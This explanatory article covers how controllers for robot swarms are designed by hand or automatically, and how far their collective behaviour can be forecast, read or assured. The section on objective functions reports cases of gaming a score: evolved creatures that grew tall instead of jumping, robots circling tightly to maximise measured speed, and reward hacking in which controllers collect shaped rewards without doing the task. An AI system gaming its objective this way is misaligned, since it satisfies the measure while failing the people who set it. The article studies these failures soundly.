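# Hand-designed and automatically designed controllers for robot swarms, and how far each can be predicted

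## What a swarm controller is and what predicting it means

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, without central control. Each robot runs a controller, a small program that turns its sensor readings into actions. Much of the literature calls this program control software, and in most research every robot in the swarm runs an identical copy. The swarm's collective behaviour is what the group does as a whole, such as gathering in one place or spreading out over an area. It results from many copies of the controller running at once, on robots that block, bump into and react to one another, rather than being programmed directly.

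Engineers accept this indirection for the benefits they hope to gain. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, gives the usual reasons: a swarm should keep working when single robots fail, because others can fill their roles, it should adapt to changing surroundings, and adding or removing robots should make little difference. But the controller is harder to write and approve, because the requirement is for the group's behaviour and the program controls a single robot.

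### Twenty robots and a black patch

The e-puck is a two-wheeled laboratory robot, 70 mm across and 50 mm high. Infrared sensors detect obstacles and measure the surrounding light, sensors underneath measure the shade of the floor, and an add-on board detects nearby e-pucks and estimates their distance and direction. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) put 20 of these robots in a twelve-sided walled arena of 4.91 square metres with a grey floor. In one mission, called homing, the robots start in the upper part of the arena and must gather on a black patch at the bottom. The score is the number of robots on the patch after 120 seconds, with a maximum of 20.

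The same mission can be run in ARGoS, a simulator built for robot swarms, which reproduces the arena and the robots. Its models of the e-puck's parts are based on measurements from real e-pucks. The controller that ran in ARGoS then runs unchanged on the physical robots. Simulated runs take few resources, so Hasselmann and colleagues let each design method use 200,000 of them to produce a single controller.

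In this set-up, each robot's controller receives eight obstacle readings, eight light readings, three floor readings, a count of the neighbours the robot detects, and a vector that summarises where those neighbours are. Each neighbour at distance *r* contributes a vector of length 1/(1 + *r*) pointing towards it, so near robots count for more than far ones. The controller outputs the speeds of the left and right wheels. The robot has no map, and in the homing mission it cannot tell where the patch is until its floor sensors pass over it. An overhead camera tracks every robot to compute the score, but it sends them no data.

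### Why one robot's rule does not settle what twenty will do

An obvious rule for homing is to wander at random and stop when the floor turns black. It is easy to work out that a single robot, given enough time, will reach the black patch and stay there. With twenty robots, the early arrivals stop at the rim, where they first meet black, and become obstacles. Whether later robots get past them depends on the size of the patch, the gaps between the stopped robots and the order of arrival, none of which appears in the program. *Dynamics of Collective Decision Making of Honeybees in Complex Temperature Fields* describes a similar effect in BEECLUST, a gathering rule for robots that researchers derived from honeybee behaviour. With too few robots the group reaches no collective decision, and with too many the robots can jam, which slows the gathering.

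In *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, a manifesto for the field, Birattari and colleagues (2019) argue that a designer cannot list in advance the encounters between robots that produce the collective behaviour, because they depend on what happens during the run. In the general case, it is therefore impossible to work back from a desired collective behaviour to the rule that each robot should follow. This rules out the ordinary engineering practice of deriving the specification of the parts from that of the whole. They allow for exceptions, since several methods support the designer for particular classes of missions under restrictive assumptions.

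Intuition is a less reliable way to predict a swarm's behaviour than a derivation, even when the controller is very simple. *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studied how e-puck robots with no memory could gather at any location. Each robot had a single forward-facing sensor that registered only whether another robot was straight ahead. Its controller consisted of four numbers: a left and a right wheel speed for when the sensor detected nothing, and another pair for when it detected a robot. Gauci and colleagues scored 194,481 combinations of these numbers in simulations of ten robots, and found that driving straight at a detected robot was an inferior choice. This is surprising because the natural strategy is to turn on the spot until a robot appears ahead and then drive straight at it. *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without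 Computation* (Steinberg and Solovey, 2025) later proved that this strategy always works with two robots. With four, it can fail if the robots start as two separate pairs, each touching face to face, because every robot pushes against its partner for ever and the pairs never meet.

### Ways of making a controller

A person can write the controller by hand. Neuroevolution uses a neural network as the controller and sets its weights, and sometimes its structure, by repeated selection and mutation. In modular design, a search algorithm selects, connects and tunes prewritten behaviours and conditions. AutoMoDe is the main family of such methods. A language model can also write the controller from a plain-language description of the mission.

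How much a person intervenes is a separate question, for which the terms of Birattari and colleagues have become standard. In manual design, a person writes the controller and revises it until it seems good enough. In semi-automatic design, a search algorithm produces the controller, but a person watches the results for the mission at hand, adjusts the process and restarts it. In automatic design, the person only states the mission. Once the mission is fixed, nobody may retune the algorithm, change the scoring formula after seeing an odd result, or try the controller on robots in the target environment and then redo the design.

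The manifesto illustrates this with an imaginary gardener, Fiorella, who takes a robot swarm to three or four customers a day. Each garden and list of requests is a new mission. Computers design the controller while she drives to the customer, and the robots have to work when she arrives. She cannot supervise the search and has no time to test the resulting controller. If she had only one garden, manual or semi-automatic design would serve her better, since an automatic method is worth developing only if it will be used for many missions. IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory where Birattari works, reserves automatic design for cases in which it is impossible or uneconomic for a person to perform, supervise or check the design. Nobody has examined Fiorella's controller when it starts to run, so anyone approving it has to rely on the method's record with earlier missions or on checks that a machine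 can carry out.

The distinction also matters for reading published results. Birattari and colleagues complain that researchers often run a search, inspect the behaviour, change the scoring formula, repeat the search, and then publish only the final setting. Such a paper shows what a skilled person can get out of a search algorithm, but gives little idea of what the algorithm would produce unaided on the next mission.

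Design methods also differ in when the design happens. Off-line design finishes before deployment, normally in simulation, while on-line design continues on the robots as they operate. Francesca and Birattari (2016) compare the two in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*. Simulation runs faster than real time, and a bad candidate cannot damage a robot. On-line design can use information about the real environment and may adapt when conditions change, but the robots have limited time and computing power, and the designer must exclude dangerous candidates beforehand. Each robot must also evaluate its own controller from what it can sense locally, and in the homing mission no single e-puck can count how many of the twenty are on the patch. An approver has no single program to examine with on-line design, because the robots typically run different controllers at any given moment.

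A difficulty specific to off-line design is the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the real world, for example in friction or in small variations between robots. It usually lowers a controller's performance on real robots.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call a swarm controller predictable or unpredictable may be referring to any of three properties, and they often switch between them when arguing about design methods.

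A controller is *forecastable* if simulation gives a good estimate of its score on real robots. If a homing controller brings 17 simulated robots to the patch on average, the forecast is good when the real robots also average about 17, even if nobody understands how the controller does it. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) addresses prediction in this sense. Someone who only has to choose between two controllers just needs simulation to rank them correctly.

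A controller is *readable* if a person can look at it and say what it will do. For example, one controller for homing has two behaviours, "explore" and "stop", and a condition, "black floor", that switches the robot from exploring to stopping. Another is the simplest kind of neural network that Hasselmann and colleagues tested, in which 24 inputs and a constant each connect to both wheels, giving 50 weights between −5 and 5. Both controllers are small, but only the first is readable. An engineer can see at once that it will stop a robot on black floor, but would have to calculate what the network does for each combination of readings. Even with the readable controller, the engineer can see only what one robot will do, and the jam at the rim of the patch shows that this can be far from knowing what twenty will do.

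A controller is *assurable* to the extent that someone can give evidence, before deployment, that it will stay within stated limits. The evidence might be a mathematical proof or a mechanism that enforces the limit. An engineer can easily cap the wheel speed in the layer beneath the controller, and the cap holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody can interpret. It is much harder to show that at least fifteen robots will be on the patch after 120 seconds, whatever their starting positions, because this limit concerns the group. If each of the twenty robots could only be exploring or stopped, the swarm would already have 2²⁰ combinations of states, more than a million, even ignoring the robots' positions. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, name this explosion of states as the weakness of early attempts to verify swarms formally.

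### A controller that is readable but not assurable

The best of the 194,481 controllers that Gauci and colleagues scored shows that a controller can have some of these properties without the others. Its four numbers, given as fractions of top speed, are −0.7 and −1 for the left and right wheels when no robot is ahead, and 1 and −1 when one is. With nothing ahead, the robot reverses clockwise around a circle with a radius of 14.45 cm, about once every eight seconds. With a robot ahead, it spins clockwise on the spot. The whole program is one if-then-else statement and is very easy to read as a description of a single robot.

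However, it is hard to imagine anyone predicting from the controller alone that the robots would gather. Gauci and colleagues watched the robots and described how it happens. Small clusters form quickly. Robots on the edge of a cluster that detect no other cluster keep moving until they reach a side from which they can detect one, so the whole cluster creeps towards its neighbours. Gauci and colleagues compare this movement to convection.

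Simulation predicted the main result well. In 100 simulated runs with 100 robots, a single cluster formed every time. In 30 trials of 15 minutes with 40 real e-pucks, all 40 robots ended in one cluster in 27 trials, two trials left one robot out, and one trial ended with separate groups of 25 and 15. On average, 98.6% of the robots were in the largest cluster. Simulation predicted less accurately how tightly the robots would pack. Their final spread was about 9% above the theoretical minimum in simulation and 49% above it in reality. This comparison is rough because the simulated swarms were larger and ran for twice as long.

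The robots are not guaranteed to gather. Gauci and colleagues offered a proof that two robots always meet, but had none for larger groups. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) then showed that any group of more than three robots can start in positions from which it never gathers. For an even number, these positions are pairs of robots placed back to back. Each robot detects nothing, tries to reverse, and is blocked by its partner.

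Steinberg and Solovey went further and proved that no choice of the four numbers gathers the robots from every start for every group size. They also found a gap in the proof for two robots, which can follow each other around the same circle without either entering the other's line of sight. In their simulations of two robots, the controller failed from 4.24% of 10,000 random starts. Larger groups can also fail without being placed exactly, because any even number of robots from four upwards, scattered at random over a large enough area, has a greater than zero probability of permanent deadlock.

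These proofs concern idealised robots that do not slip, push one another or suffer from noise. According to Daymude and colleagues, real e-pucks do not stay stuck in the back-to-back position because collisions and slipping jostle them free. Such disturbances help the swarm but do not guarantee that it will gather. Steinberg and Solovey added wheel noise and slippage to simulations that began with a ring of robots around a single one, and at every setting they tried, some runs failed to gather. A guarantee about a model, favourable or not, applies to real robots only as far as the model's assumptions hold for them.

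### Who needs which kind of prediction

In 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. They attributed this partly to cheap, limited research robots and partly to the reluctance of regulators and operators, who face uncertain behaviour and collective decisions that nobody can explain to them. Swarms of flying drones typically need waivers and exemptions, which vary by jurisdiction. Uncertain behaviour and unexplained decisions need different remedies, because a more accurate simulator doesn't explain a neural network, and people who can read a controller may still be unable to predict how the group will behave.

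In *Designing robot swarms*, Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024) treat approval as one of several connected difficulties. Using terms from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, they call finding rules that produce one collective behaviour a puzzle, and finding a method that can handle many missions a problem. They call getting large swarms to work outside the laboratory a mess, because the design of the controller cannot be separated from safety, regulation, cost and the people and machines nearby. They want ways to monitor, explain and verify what swarms do, in unusual conditions as well as in normal operation.

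The choice of what "predicting" means matters most for military drones. Kegeleirs and Birattari mention them as a likely source of public distrust towards swarms in general, but a more immediate problem for the people who approve such a system is that a good average can hide a bad run. The e-puck trials had an average score of 98.6%, but one ended with two separate groups, which merged about three minutes after the experimenters restarted the robots. An officer reviewing an armed swarm has to ask what it could do in those three minutes, and can't tell from an accurate forecast of the average score. The officer would need evidence that the drones will stay within stated limits, such as an assigned area, even on the worst run.

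## Stating the mission as a score to maximise

A search algorithm compares thousands of controllers by running each one in simulation and scoring the result with a formula called the objective function. Bozhinoski and Birattari (2022), in *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms*, define a mission as an environment, a swarm and an objective function. The environment and the swarm determine what can happen in a run, and the objective function measures how good the outcome is. Designers usually start with an informal idea of what they want and turn it into a formula by hand, a step that Bozhinoski and Birattari consider error-prone and hard to repeat. Since automatic design allows no later correction, a mistake in the formula affects the controllers that the robots end up running.

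### Four missions and their formulas

The missions that Hasselmann and colleagues gave their 20 e-pucks are typical. In the table, *N* is the number of robots, *T* is the end of the run, and *I*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if robot *i* is in the target area at time *t* and 0 otherwise.

| Mission | What the robots should do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collect in a shelter with walls on three sides | Σ *I*ᵢ(*t*), summed over all *N* robots and every time step up to *T* |
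| Homing | Collect on a black patch | Σ *I*ᵢ(*T*), summed over all *N* robots at the end only |
| Foraging | Travel between food sources and a nest | *K*, the number of round trips |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | *K* − *K*′, correct crossings minus wrong ones |

The gathering formula adds a point for every time step a robot spends in the area, so arriving early and staying put both raise the score. The homing formula counts only the robots in the area at the last instant.

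The choice between a summed score and an end score can change which controller wins. In an invented example, a run lasts 120 seconds, or 1,200 time steps. Controller A keeps 15 robots in the area for the first 900 steps and 8 for the last 300, while controller B keeps 10 there throughout. A has the higher summed score, 15 × 900 + 8 × 300 = 15,900 against 10 × 1,200 = 12,000, but B has the higher end score, 10 against 8.

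Both formulas are reasonable translations of "gather in the area". A is the better controller if the robots are guarding something there, and B is better if a truck comes to collect them when the time is up. The sum also does not depend on the order of events. If A's two phases were reversed, its sum would still be 15,900, but its end score would be 15. Twenty robots that stay for 600 steps and then all leave score 12,000, the same as B, which keeps ten robots there throughout.

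### What the formulas omit

None of the four formulas has a term for collisions or for the ground a robot crosses on its way. The arena for the gathering mission contains two black circles that have no role in the task, and robots can park on them without a penalty. If a customer had wanted those circles clear, using this formula would still have produced the same controllers. At the gate, a swarm with thirty correct crossings and twenty wrong ones scores 10, the same as a swarm with ten correct crossings and no wrong ones, although the first has a lot of oncoming traffic. The foraging score is the same whether all the robots share the work or a few do nearly all of it.

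Scores also often leave out energy use. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, trained simulated robots to explore indoor spaces with a single camera each. Their best controller explored about as well as conventional controllers that rely on more expensive distance sensors, and used 31.4% less energy on average. If the score had counted only the regions visited, it would have been about the same for both.

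A mission's score may barely penalise something the mission forbids. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) includes a mission called coverage with forbidden areas, in which 20 e-pucks must spread through an arena while avoiding three black circles. The score is 250 − *E*[*d*(*T*)]. Here *d*(*T*) is the distance, when the run ends, from a point in the arena to the nearest robot that is not on a black circle, *E* averages this over all points, and 250 is the largest value the average can take. The only penalty for finishing on a black circle is that the robot doesn't count towards the coverage. Robots can cross the circles any number of times during the three-minute run without a penalty. Someone who approved a drone swarm based on such a score would not know how often the drones had entered the forbidden areas.

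The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the score. Suppose, in another invented example, that the foraging score becomes *K* − 5*V*, where *V* is the number of times a robot enters forbidden ground. A controller that makes 40 round trips and never trespasses scores 40. One that takes a short cut makes 60 trips with three entries and scores higher, at 45. The short cut still raises the score whenever the extra trips add more than the penalty subtracts. A larger penalty would discourage trespassing further, but a high score still would not guarantee that the robots stay out on any particular run.

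### When the score is high and the result is wrong

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. Several involve scores that did not measure what the researcher wanted. In one, a researcher wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them by the height their centre of gravity reached. Evolution produced very tall creatures that stood still. The researcher then scored them by how high the lowest part of the body rose, and got tall creatures that somersaulted without jumping.

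Those creatures were single bodies, but Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, describe a milder case in a swarm of three TurtleBot 4 wheeled research robots. In a mission called full speed, the score was the swarm's average forward speed. Controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, usually drove the robots in tight circles. At the robots' top speed of 0.31 metres per second and fastest turn of 1.9 radians per second, such a circle has a radius of 16 cm. Robots controlled by a person covered the whole arena but scored lower, because they had to stop and turn at each wall. The circling fulfils the mission as written, and is wrong only if whoever asked for speed also wanted the robots to cover ground.

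Rewarding speed had worse results in *Evolving Multi-Objective Neural Network Controllers for Robot Swarms*, where Mason and Hauert (2023) evolved a network in a simple simulator that prevented robots from running into one another, so driving fast carried no risk of a crash during the design. In Webots, a simulator with more realistic physics, the robots collided, overturned and stayed where they lay. Mason and Hauert dealt with this by lowering the maximum wheel speed, which is not part of the score, from 80 to 60 radians per second. Their speed term also adds up the absolute speeds along the two axes of the arena, so a robot driving diagonally scores 41% more than one driving equally fast along an axis.

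Kraus and Kuckling also did not score collisions, and in simulation their robots could bump into one another when gathering. The real robots had a protective layer that overrode the controller when it detected a possible collision and turned the robot until the way was clear, so the robots stopped farther apart than in simulation. The search had designed the controllers without this layer, and with it they performed worse at gathering and at full speed.

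Nobody knows how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues chose striking stories from 90 submissions, so their collection cannot be used to estimate a rate. They also point out that researchers tend to fix the problem without reporting it.

Writing a more detailed score does not always solve the problem. Kraus and Kuckling explain that a score measuring only the outcome may give the search no guidance at the start, since a swarm that almost completes a round trip gets the same zero as one that never moves. But if the designer adds rewards for how the robots should go about the task, a controller may collect those rewards without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. In their own foraging mission, a robot earned 10 points for each item it picked up or dropped off. Robots that a person directed usually scored more than 150, while no run of a PPO-trained controller reached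 100. Kraus and Kuckling suspect that the arena gave the robots too little to navigate by, so the score may not be the only reason the trained controller did poorly.

According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), as a task grows more complex, a suitable scoring formula becomes harder to write and the search becomes more vulnerable to deception, in which improvements in the score lead away from good solutions. Some researchers therefore drop the objective and search only for new behaviours.

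The damage from a poor score also depends on the design method. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) compares a conventional learning algorithm with a modular one under two rewards. One reward aligns each robot's interests with the swarm's. The other is purely selfish, rewarding a robot for time without collisions and penalising it for time spent dealing with them. When the selfish reward replaced the aligned one, the conventional algorithm did much worse and the modular one did as well as before. The researchers have no explanation yet, so it is risky to count on the same robustness elsewhere.

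### Several criteria at once

If one score omits too much, the designer can write several, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Mason and Hauert did this with two conflicting goals, staying close to the centre of the arena and moving fast. They also fed the two weights into the network, alongside the readings of four distance sensors, so that an operator could change the behaviour after the design was finished. They trained the network at three settings of the weights. With all the weight on speed, the robots drove in large circles. With equal weights, they drove in smaller circles near the middle, and with all the weight on the centre, they went there and stayed. The operator still has to choose the weights, and equal weights do not make the goals equally important. One score is a distance and the other a speed, so changing the unit of distance would change the balance.

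Other ways of merging scores can rank the same controllers differently. Suppose one controller scores 0.9 on the first criterion and 0.1 on the second, and another scores 0.5 on both. A sum with equal weights gives both the same score. The hypervolume, which for a single controller is the area of the rectangle between its pair of scores and a reference point, here set to zero, is larger for the balanced controller (0.25 against 0.09). A third option, the l2-norm, treats the scores as coordinates and measures a straight-line distance.

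*Automatic design of robot swarms under concurrent design criteria* (Garzón Ramos, Pagnozzi and colleagues, 2024) compared all three ways of merging the scores with keeping them separate. Its e-pucks had to perform two missions one after the other, each with its own score. The team's method, Mandarina, assembles controllers from modules and keeps the two scores separate throughout the search. In realistic simulations and demonstrations with physical robots, modular methods outperformed the others, and did best when they kept the scores separate. In Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions* (2024), Garzón Ramos explained that the main challenge was to find a single controller that did well at both missions, and that the study covered 15 such pairs with 20 robots.

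This spares the designer from choosing weights, but someone still has to choose the criteria and write a formula for each. Both criteria in these experiments were tasks. Garzón Ramos expects real swarms to work under constraints that concern their surroundings and the people in them, so a trial in which a task conflicted with a safety requirement would be more useful to someone who has to approve a swarm.

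### Learning the score from examples

Showing a good result is often easier than writing a formula for it. Gharbi and colleagues built a method called Demo-Cho that starts from five examples of where the robots should be when the mission ends. In a program called Orchestra, the user builds the arena and places the robots. Demo-Cho then works out an objective function that would favour such arrangements, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning.

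Demo-Cho first turns each arrangement into a list of numbers. For every robot, it measures the distance *x* to each landmark, meaning each black or white region and the nearest other robot. It converts each distance to 10^(−2*x*/*d*), where *d* is the diameter of the arena. The result is 1 at the landmark, 0.1 at half the arena's width and 0.01 at its full width. If a wall blocks the straight path to a region, the value is 0. Because the robots are interchangeable, Demo-Cho sorts the values for each landmark from the nearest robot to the farthest. In homing, with one region and 20 robots, the list has 40 numbers, and the learned score is a weighted sum of them.

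The weights come from a loop:

1. Demo-Cho runs a random controller and records the arrangements it produces.
2. A standard classifier, the support vector machine, looks for the weighting that best separates the user's examples from the arrangements that controllers have produced so far.
3. Chocolate, a modular method of the AutoMoDe family, designs a new controller to maximise the score with those weights, using 10,000 simulated runs.
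4. The new controller's arrangements join the earlier ones, and the process returns to the second step, for 50 rounds in all.

Gharbi and colleagues tested this on four missions, including homing and coverage with forbidden areas, and scored the results with the original formulas, which Demo-Cho had not received. In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as Chocolate and a basic neuroevolution method, both of which had the formulas. All three did worse on real robots, but Demo-Cho still matched Chocolate on every mission, and both beat neuroevolution on one. Demo-Cho had a large computing advantage, with fifty times as many simulated runs as either of the other methods.

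The learned weights made sense in three missions. In the fourth, coverage with forbidden areas, they rewarded the swarm for having a robot close to each black circle, although one would expect a penalty. The robots still behaved sensibly, apart from two outliers. Closeness probably helped the classifier tell the examples from the failures, because when robots spread evenly around three circles, some end up near each one. The classifier picks up whatever the examples have in common, which may not be why the person chose them. A safety check of this score would find an incentive to approach the forbidden areas.

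Examples of final positions also contain no information about the robots' routes, so they leave out collisions along the way, as the homing formula does. Gharbi and colleagues acknowledge that when a new mission has no formula, the field still lacks an agreed way to test whether the swarm has learned what the person meant.

Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms that perform composite missions*, extended the idea to sequences of two missions, with five examples for each mission. In one of the 12 sequences they tried, the examples for the first mission showed the robots gathered at the centre of the arena, but the robots stopped near the edge of a white circle, where they could see the walls and react promptly to the signal there. Under another version of the method, the robots got trapped inside the circle because they could not see the walls. Following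 the examples less exactly therefore helped the swarm complete the sequence, but a person had to watch the videos to tell that it was not a mistake.

Kraus and Kuckling recorded whole runs in which a person directed simulated robots with commands such as "stop" and "come". A network learns to tell these recordings from the behaviour of the controller in training, and the controller is rewarded when the network mistakes its behaviour for a recording. The network compares 23 measures of the swarm as a whole, such as average speed and how recently a robot visited each part of the arena. This worked well in the full-speed mission. The robots learned from the recordings to cover the arena, which the person wanted but the speed formula left out. They also scored higher than the person's runs because they steered away from walls without stopping.

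Gathering went less well. The person had brought the robots together quickly and left them standing for the rest of the 51 seconds, so the controllers learned mainly to stand still. In foraging, the controllers made the robots wander at random and pick up items by accident. The person could see the entire arena, while a robot had no map and could detect others only within two metres, so some demonstrations showed behaviour that no controller could reproduce. This approach requires someone to choose the measures that describe the swarm and check that the robots can sense enough to do what the recordings show.

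### A fixed language for missions

Bozhinoski and Birattari kept the formula but had software write it. In their Swarm Mission Language, the user describes the arena, the robots and the goal in structured English, and software generates the files the simulator needs, including the code that computes the score. One description specifies a hexagonal arena with sides of 1 m, a black patch with a radius of 25 cm at its centre, 15 e-pucks, a time limit of 360 seconds, and a reward for each robot on the patch. Chocolate then designs the controller. Bozhinoski and Birattari used this process for three missions, starting from written descriptions and ending with controllers running on real robots.

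The language's editor reports an error if the user leaves out the arena or the objective, or gives a circle a radius but no centre. Two laboratories that use the same text will also get the same formula. But rewards and penalties can so far depend only on whether robots or objects are in a given region, which is enough for gathering and foraging but not for flocking or reaching a collective decision. The underlying model includes collisions as a type of event, but the 2022 version of the language cannot score them. Bozhinoski and Birattari left safety and energy use for later versions, and had not yet tested the language on the non-technical users it is meant for.

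A complete description can still contain a doubtful choice. In one of the three missions, ten robots must move to a white triangle on the far side of an obstacle. If more than five are there, the swarm earns a reward minus a small penalty for each robot outside. With five or fewer, neither the reward nor the penalty applies, so a swarm with five robots on the triangle scores the same as one that never left the start. A swarm with six there scores well even though it left four behind. The editor accepts this scoring rule, but only the person who wants the robots moved can judge whether six out of ten is enough.

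## Designing the controller by hand

Most people who write a swarm controller by hand work by trial and error, also known as code-and-fix. The designer guesses a rule for one robot, simulates the whole group, compares the result with what the group should do, and changes the rule. Once the simulated swarm behaves well enough, the designer loads the controller onto real robots, but often has to return to the simulation.

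Garzón Ramos and Hauert expect hand design to work for one collective behaviour at a time, given enough time, expertise and effort. Each new mission requires all three again. Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) call the process unstructured and say that the quality of the swarm depends completely on the designer's expertise and ingenuity. When the swarm doesn't behave as intended, the designer can only use intuition to decide which line of the program to change.

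Knowing when to stop testing is also hard. In simulations by Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023, *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*), performance above a critical number of robots was either nearly optimal or minimal. They speculate that a swarm tuned to its best size may be on its way to a breakdown while it still performs well. A designer who watches a few good runs could easily miss the risk.

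### A gathering rule with two states

Suppose ten robots must all gather on the same black spot, and they can use either of two equal spots, each large enough for all of them. Each robot has two states, walking and waiting. The designer first tries the obvious rule for homing, which is to walk at random and stop for good on black. The designer can reject this rule without a simulation. If each robot is independently equally likely to reach either spot first, the probability that all ten stop on the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

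The designer then lets a waiting robot leave with a fixed probability, say 5% each second. A robot now waits for 20 seconds on average, so the swarm won't stay split between the spots permanently. But the robots are also unlikely to stay gathered for long, because the chance that ten gathered robots all stay for another ten seconds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. In the next version, a robot is likely to leave if few others are nearby and likely to stay if many are. Biologists have described similar behaviour in cockroaches.

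The designer can foresee that a lone robot will soon move on, and that large clusters will tend to grow as small ones lose robots. The designer can much less easily foresee how long the robots will take to form a single cluster, or whether fifty robots would ever do so. As in the homing mission, that depends on how much the robots obstruct one another.

Someone who writes a controller by hand knows what each line is for, which makes the controller more readable, but still has to find out what the group will do. Even experts who know a rule completely can misjudge it. The roboticist Aaron Becker conjectured that the four-number gathering controller of Gauci and colleagues would make robots circle forever if they started in a symmetrical ring. When Daymude and colleagues simulated this with three, five and ten robots, every group packed together almost as tightly as possible, although the small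 groups kept touching and moving apart. Others made the opposite mistake and accepted a proof for two robots that had a gap, which went unnoticed for about a decade until Steinberg and Solovey found it.

### Property-driven design

Researchers have proposed several more principled ways to design by hand, but in 2016 *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* judged a generally applicable one to be far off. Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012), in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, developed a method with four phases and demonstrated it on the two-spot mission:

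1. The designer states the required properties in a formal language.
2. The designer builds a mathematical model of the swarm, checks it against the properties, and revises it until they hold.
3. The designer implements the controller in simulation, and corrects the model if the results disagree.
4. The designer moves the controller to real robots, again going back if an assumption fails.

One property was that all the robots should gather on the same spot within 1,000 seconds, with as high a probability as possible. The other was that, once gathered, they should stay together for at least ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

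The model counts only how many robots are on each spot and how many are elsewhere, not their exact positions. This keeps it small, since 50 robots can be divided among three places in only 1,326 ways if it doesn't matter which robot is where. At each step, a walking robot's chance of entering a spot is the spot's share of the floor, about 8% in the smallest arena. PRISM, a model-checking program, then computes the probability that the swarm meets each property over every possible run of the model. It can also try many probabilities of leaving a spot and report the best.

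The table gives the probability of gathering within 1,000 seconds for the two versions of the leaving rule, and the number of simulated runs in which the better version succeeded.

| Robots | Fixed leaving probability (model) | Leaving depends on neighbours (model) | Leaving depends on neighbours (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs |
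| 50 | 0.000088 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs |

Before anyone had written a robot program, the model showed that the fixed probability was a poor choice. It also identified the best settings for the better rule, which the simulations confirmed. But its forecasts for 20 and 50 robots were much too optimistic. Brambilla and colleagues attribute this to robots spending time avoiding one another and blocking the spots, although each robot had about twice as much floor space in the larger arenas as in the small one. Distance may also have contributed, since robots in the model jump to a spot instead of travelling there.

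Lowering the chance of entering a spot reduced the model's results to 0.53 for 20 robots and 0.01 for 50. This correction was made after the correct results were known, so it gives little evidence of how well the model would forecast a new case. Ten real e-pucks then satisfied both properties in all ten trials, but the model had already been right for groups of ten before the correction.

Property-driven design therefore helps make a swarm forecastable, provided that the model includes everything that determines the outcome. If the model described the swarm exactly, the method would also make the swarm assurable, because the check covers every run of the model. In principle, the method suits any mission that someone can model. Brambilla and colleagues acknowledge, however, that space, time and interactions between robots are hard to model, and that turning the model into a robot's program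 can still take ingenuity.

### Supervisory control theory

A designer who translates a correct model into code by hand can make mistakes. Supervisory control theory, which engineers use mostly in manufacturing, avoids this by generating the controller from the specification. In *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics* (2016), Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues used it on e-pucks and on Kilobots, which are small robots built for experiments with large swarms.

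The theory treats everything a robot does or senses as a sequence of events. Controllable events are commands, such as "move forward", and uncontrollable events are signals the controller cannot prevent, such as the arrival of a message. The designer draws two sets of small state machines, diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to another. One set describes everything the robot can do, and the other restricts which commands it may give and when. Software then produces the controller, called a supervisor:

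1. It combines the machines into one, in which an event can occur only if every machine that contains it allows it.
2. It deletes any state in which a forbidden uncontrollable event could occur, along with any state from which uncontrollable events alone could lead there.
3. It deletes any state from which the robot could no longer reach a state that the designer has marked as safe, such as the end of a task.
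4. It repeats the deletions until there is nothing left to remove, and converts the result into code.

The finished supervisor leaves the robot as much freedom as the specification permits. In one of the four missions that Lopes and colleagues tried, each leader robot broadcast one of three colours and the followers had to separate into groups. A follower that received two or more colours could move at random, and any other follower could only stop. The same supervisors ran on both kinds of robot, in ten trials each.

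The theory guarantees that a follower receiving a single colour will not be given a command to move, but not that the followers will separate, so Lopes and colleagues had to check this by watching the robots' lights. They also counted a follower that received no signal as separated, so a swarm that had strayed out of range of every leader would have passed the check.

In a mission with 600 Kilobots, each leader had to collect equal numbers of two classes of follower, give or take one. The specification applied this limit to the offers a leader sent, not to the followers that joined, so a lost offer could leave the group unbalanced without any robot breaking a rule.

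Lopes and colleagues also used the theory to generate the gathering controller of Gauci and colleagues. The supervisor is formally free of deadlock, but robots running it can block each other for ever if they start back to back. The formal guarantee covers only the program, which can still respond if its sensor detects a robot, and the list of events does not include two robots pushing against each other. In ten trials with 40 e-pucks, the working robots gathered every time, although one to three robots stopped responding in half the trials.

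Supervisory control can therefore guarantee that a single robot stays within set limits. This guarantee assumes that the designer has listed the right events, the sensors report them correctly, and the hand-written code connecting events to motors works. It covers only missions that a designer can describe as discrete events with a finite number of states, which excludes, for example, counting neighbours without an upper limit.

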